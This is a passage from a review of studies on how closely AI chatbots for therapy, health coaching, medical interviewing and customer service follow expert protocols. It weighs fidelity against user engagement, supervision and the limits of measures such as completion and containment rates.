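Expectations probably didn't distort the ratings much. In the generative group, 66% correctly guessed their version, compared with 34% in the scripted group. If everyone chose one of the two versions, about two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative one.

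After the trial, the company's team reviewed all 2,207 generated replies. None gave medical advice or a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. The reviewers found four replies undesirable. Three were in Spanish, to a user who had written in Spanish. The fourth told a user with a hangover that drinking too much can mean "having a good time and creating memories". It still passed the review because no rule covered it, although many clinicians would object to it in a mental health app.

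If the replies were independent, finding no failures in 2,207 of them would make a failure rate above about 0.14% unlikely. But failures may cluster in a few difficult conversations. If we count users instead of replies, finding no failures among 81 people is still compatible with up to 3.6% of users encountering one. The review also looked only for departures, so it would have passed a reply that left out part of an exercise.

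### Expert scripts, followed closely or loosely

*Script-Strategy Aligned Generation* (Sun, de Wit and colleagues, 2025) compared a wider range of control. Fifteen research associates with degrees in clinical or health psychology wrote 1,876 lines of dialogue to encourage physical activity. They based the lines on cognitive behavioural therapy and motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of telling them what to do.

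In the first study, 43 people each tried four chatbots in a 30-minute online session:

- a scripted chatbot that used only the experts' lines;
- a free chatbot, GPT-4o with a short prompt giving it the role of a psychotherapist and a topic;
- a trained chatbot, GPT-4o with further training on the scripts;
- a guided chatbot, GPT-4o with the script's permitted next steps in its prompt at every turn.

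The researchers counted how many of the experts' questions each chatbot asked. Users rated the conversations from 1 to 5.

| Chatbot | Experts' questions asked | Empathy | Adherence to motivational interviewing | Motivation to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 98.8% | 2.53 | 3.13 | 2.86 |
| Free | 12.6% | 2.99 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Trained | 70.2% | 2.94 | 3.31 | 3.00 |
| Guided | 96.4% | 3.07 | 3.74 | 3.42 |

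The guided chatbot asked almost as many of the required questions as the scripted one and had the highest average ratings. Its advantage was statistically significant on all three ratings in the table against the scripted chatbot, and on adherence and dialogue relevance against the free chatbot. Following the experts' steps therefore didn't make the conversation worse for users, as long as the model could choose the words. One participant liked that the guided chatbot could answer a specific question and then return to the earlier topic.

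The free chatbot's 12.6% is a poor measure of its quality, because it was not given the experts' questions and might have asked equally good ones of its own. A fairer test would have included the aims of each topic in its prompt. The adherence ratings came from users, who may not know what motivational interviewing requires. Most participants were under 35, and if the 30 minutes covered all four chatbots and the surveys, each conversation lasted less than eight minutes.

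The second study tested whether experts need to write the whole script. Sun and colleagues kept the experts' questions and advice, 704 lines or 37.5% of the total, and dropped the other lines and the fixed order of the dialogue. At each turn, one call to a model selects whether to ask a question, give advice or reflect back what the person has said. A second call generates the reply, paraphrasing an expert's line for questions and advice but producing reflections without one.

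Twenty-one people used the chatbots for ten days. Each spent five days with the scripted version and five with either the fully guided version or the partly scripted one. Users rated the fully guided version 3.54 for empathy and 4.04 for usability, and the partly scripted version 3.70 and 4.09. None of the differences between these two was statistically significant. Both generative versions scored higher than the scripted version on empathy and usability.

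The comparison between the generative versions had only about ten people on each side and could easily have missed a difference of half a point on a five-point scale, so it is weak evidence that the two are equally good. The results were users' ratings, motivation and daily steps, which don't show whether the partly scripted version still asked the required questions. In separate tests on recorded counselling, the best model's choice of move matched the human label 63.6% of the time on one dataset and 47.2% on another. The researchers reasonably point out that several moves can be right at the same moment, but a protocol with a mandatory question would need a more reliable way to ensure the chatbot asks it.

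The saving in experts' time is also uncertain. Nobody measured how long the lines took to write, and the 704 that remain may have been the hardest.

The scripted version also did better on motivation than the paper's discussion suggests. Average motivation rose from 3.74 to 4.07 with it, and to 4.13 and 4.14 with the others. But the paper's statistical model estimates a gain of only 0.11 points for the scripted version, compared with about 0.4 for the others. Daily steps fell at first with the scripted version and rose with the generative ones, but with so few people, a few unusual days could explain this.

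### High fidelity and annoyed users

Users can dislike a chatbot even when an expert rates its fidelity highly. In *Structured Large Language Model Workflows for Motivational Interviewing in Health Behavior Change* (2026), Shenoi, Li and colleagues tested Aimi, a chatbot that takes people through the four stages of motivational interviewing: building trust, choosing a focus, drawing out reasons for change, and planning.

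Aimi splits each turn into small tasks for a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model first checks whether the conversation has met the current stage's goals, and software moves to the next stage only if it has. The model also checks for off-topic messages. It then plans a response using techniques that suit the stage, and writes the reply.

Eighteen adults in Singapore each played a physically inactive person in three text sessions of about 20 minutes: one with Aimi, one with a rule-based chatbot that offered answers to click on, and one with a human coach. The coach was a member of the research group who had taken a ten-hour online course and a two-day refresher. One expert in motivational interviewing rated the transcripts. The table gives the median scores.

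| Measure | Aimi | Novice human coach | Rule-based chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflections per question | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Open questions | 90% | 61% | 50% |
| Reflections that added meaning | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| User's statements favoring change | 91% | 73% | 67% |
| Overall coach rating (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Aimi did at least as well as the coach on every measure here, though only the differences in open questions and statements favoring change were statistically significant. The overall rating of 4 means average competence. Users' ratings of the three did not differ significantly overall, even though the rule-based chatbot scored lower on fidelity.

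In written comments, users said they liked how Aimi adapted to what they told it, but several found its constant paraphrasing robotic. One person said it "got kind of annoying after a while". Another asked for a suggestion and got a question back. Shenoi and colleagues call this a "fidelity-engagement" paradox and conclude that designers have to balance accurate technique against natural conversation.

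The fault may lie in the chatbot rather than the protocol. Motivational interviewing allows a counsellor to give advice with the person's permission, and someone who asks for a suggestion has given it. The rating scale counts reflections and open questions, so a chatbot can score well by overusing them. A rule that limits repetition and requires Aimi to answer direct requests for advice would constrain it further and probably make it less annoying.

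The comparison with the coach has other problems. The coach took a median of 38 seconds to reply, compared with about five for Aimi, and users complained about the wait. Participants were acting, which probably made it easier for them to talk about changing. The order of the sessions depended on when the coach was available. The study also didn't test a version of Aimi without the workflow, so it can't show how much less useful the workflow itself made Aimi.

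### Finishing a program

People can also respond to a tightly structured chatbot by leaving, which end-of-session ratings don't measure. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) followed 147 English-speaking adults for three weeks. They randomly assigned 60 to unstructured conversations with ChatGPT, 43 to no chatbot, and 44 to ChatMind, an app with structured sessions of solution-focused therapy, in which the chatbot helps the user identify a problem and find a small step towards solving it.

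Both chatbot groups were supposed to have three sessions a week. In the ChatMind group, 39% of users completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% in the ChatGPT group. The paper calls this "fidelity to the intervention protocol", but it measures whether users completed their sessions. The researchers did not score how well the chatbot delivered the therapy, so ChatMind could have followed its protocol perfectly in every session despite the lower completion rate.

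The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the structure of the therapy is only one possible cause. ChatMind users had to obtain a promotional code to start, and Kuta and colleagues think this put some of them off. ChatMind also required at least about 50 minutes of use each week, with one session of about 30 minutes and two of about ten, while the ChatGPT group needed only three ten-minute conversations.

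The researchers also counted sessions differently. They tracked ChatMind sessions through the code and included any that a user had started. ChatGPT users confirmed each week that they had done their sessions, and some may have said so when they hadn't. A fair test of structure would use the same app, access, session length and tracking for everyone, and vary only how closely the chatbot follows the therapy.

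Lower completion didn't lead to a clearly worse result. On a scale from 0 to 27, depression scores fell 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than in the group without a chatbot. Both differences were smaller than the 3.3 points the researchers consider the minimum that matters to patients. The true difference between the two chatbots could be more than two points in either direction, so this trial can't show whether the structure helped, hurt or made no difference.

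Many people also dropped out, and the paper gives conflicting figures for how many. According to the text, 28 of the 44 ChatMind users completed the final survey, but a table lists 29 of the 44 as dropouts.

### Therabot and AMIE under supervision

Two better-known studies had encouraging results, but neither compared degrees of control. Researchers at Dartmouth College trained Therabot, a generative therapy chatbot, on dialogue they modeled on evidence-based practice. In their trial, 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder used it, and 104 others had no access. The users received prompts to use it for four weeks, then could keep using it without prompts for another four. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average reductions of 51% in depression symptoms, 31% in anxiety symptoms, and 19% in concerns about body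 image and weight. People used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients do with human therapists.

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found that clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies, while most other studies reported no human monitoring. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) report that staff stepped in 15 times over a participant's safety and 13 times to correct a reply. An operator who released the same chatbot without supervisors couldn't assume the same results.

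The researchers checked conversations against best practice during the trial, but Dartmouth gives no fidelity score for them. The only figure it gives is for earlier versions, over two years before, when more than 90% of replies were consistent with best practice. That figure covers individual replies, not whether a patient received a full course of treatment. The trial is good evidence that a supervised generative chatbot can help people, but it can't show whether tighter control would have made Therabot safer or less engaging, because the comparison group had no chatbot.

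AMIE, Google's medical interviewer, had more freedom in its first clinic study than g-AMIE had with patient actors. In the clinic study, AMIE could tell patients about possible diagnoses and, if they asked, next steps to discuss with their doctor. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients in Boston chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The system took each patient through five phases, from the main complaint to a final chance for the patient to ask questions, and chose what to ask.

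A physician watched every chat live through a shared screen and could stop it if the patient was in distress or at risk. No physician stopped a chat, though with only 100 patients, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. Physicians spoke to patients three times: once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct a message from AMIE that described a past operation as upcoming.

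Physicians rated how well AMIE took a history, but the study didn't measure whether it completed its five phases. Among the 98 patients in the analysis, the physicians found the past medical history inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. In 43 cases, AMIE left out the family history and the physicians considered this acceptable. A simple checklist would have recorded 43 omissions. This is an example of flexibility within fidelity, and of how requiring every question every time could lengthen a conversation for no benefit.

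Patients mostly rated AMIE favorably, and in 75% of the surveys where doctors could judge its summary, they said it helped them prepare for the appointment. But the study had no more tightly constrained version for comparison, and people who agree to chat with an AI for a study are probably more open to it than the average patient.

The supervision also made the system less useful. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen, so the study excluded anyone who had only a phone. Of the 114 who started, 14 did not complete the study chat, mostly because of technical problems or departures from the study's procedures. Brodeur and colleagues report that many patients needed help with the set-up.

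### Resolution and handovers in customer service

Customer-service tests show that tighter control can help or hurt. The ToolGuard verifier made some airline agents less reliable, while PolicyGuide made GPT 5.4 much more reliable on telecom repairs. But the customers in these tests were simulated, so the results don't show whether real customers would tolerate PolicyGuide's much longer conversations or be satisfied with the service. Salesforce's experience with banning any mention of other companies' products is closer to real use, but its account doesn't include resolution or satisfaction rates from before and after it dropped the ban.

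Operators who measure for themselves how much usefulness a constraint takes away need to be careful with the containment rate, a common measure of the share of conversations that end without a handover to staff. A customer who gives up without reaching staff counts as a success.

| Result | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by the chatbot | 600 | 600 |
| Handed to staff | 250 | 150 |
| Gave up | 150 | 250 |
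| Containment rate | 75% | 85% |
| Solved in the end | 825 | 735 |

The stricter chatbot has the better containment rate, but 90 fewer customers get their problem solved. The containment rate can also make a stricter chatbot look worse than it is. If the protocol requires a handover, for example when a customer reports fraud, a stricter chatbot will have a lower containment rate because it makes the required handovers.

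A better way to measure usefulness is to contact a random sample of customers a few days later, including those who left early, and ask whether the problem was solved. Satisfaction surveys at the end of a chat miss most of the people who gave up. Ideally, an outside evaluator should do the sampling, since both the company and its software supplier benefit from a high score. The company has to check fidelity to the protocol separately, because a customer who received a refund against the rules will probably report that everything went well.

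### Whether structure drives people away

Structure seems to reduce a chatbot's usefulness only a little when it applies to the steps of a conversation, and more when it applies to the wording. Sun and colleagues' guided chatbot followed nearly all of the experts' steps and had the best ratings, while the fully scripted one had the worst rating for empathy. The scripted version of Woebot misunderstood users far more often than the generative version did.

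Some people want more structure than they get. Many users in the early CLARITY pilot wanted more questions. Users of the rule-based coach in the Aimi study liked its speed and clickable answers, even though they found it shallow.

The main evidence that rigid flows drive people away is ChatMind's completion rate and users' comments. Neither is strong evidence, but the studies that found little downside rewarded participants, which gave them a reason to sit through conversations they might otherwise have abandoned. Sun and colleagues paid their participants or gave them study credits, and the people who tested Aimi received a voucher after a laboratory session. The only reward in the ChatMind trial was access to the app, so people who lost interest had little reason to continue.

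For a single conversation, an operator can probably enforce the order of the steps without annoying most people, as long as the model can respond to what they say in its own words. It is less clear whether people will come back for weeks. A program can reduce the risk that they stop without loosening the therapy. ChatMind, for example, could keep its solution-focused steps but let people choose when to talk and for how long. Kuta and colleagues recommend testing such flexible schedules with people who are seeking treatment.
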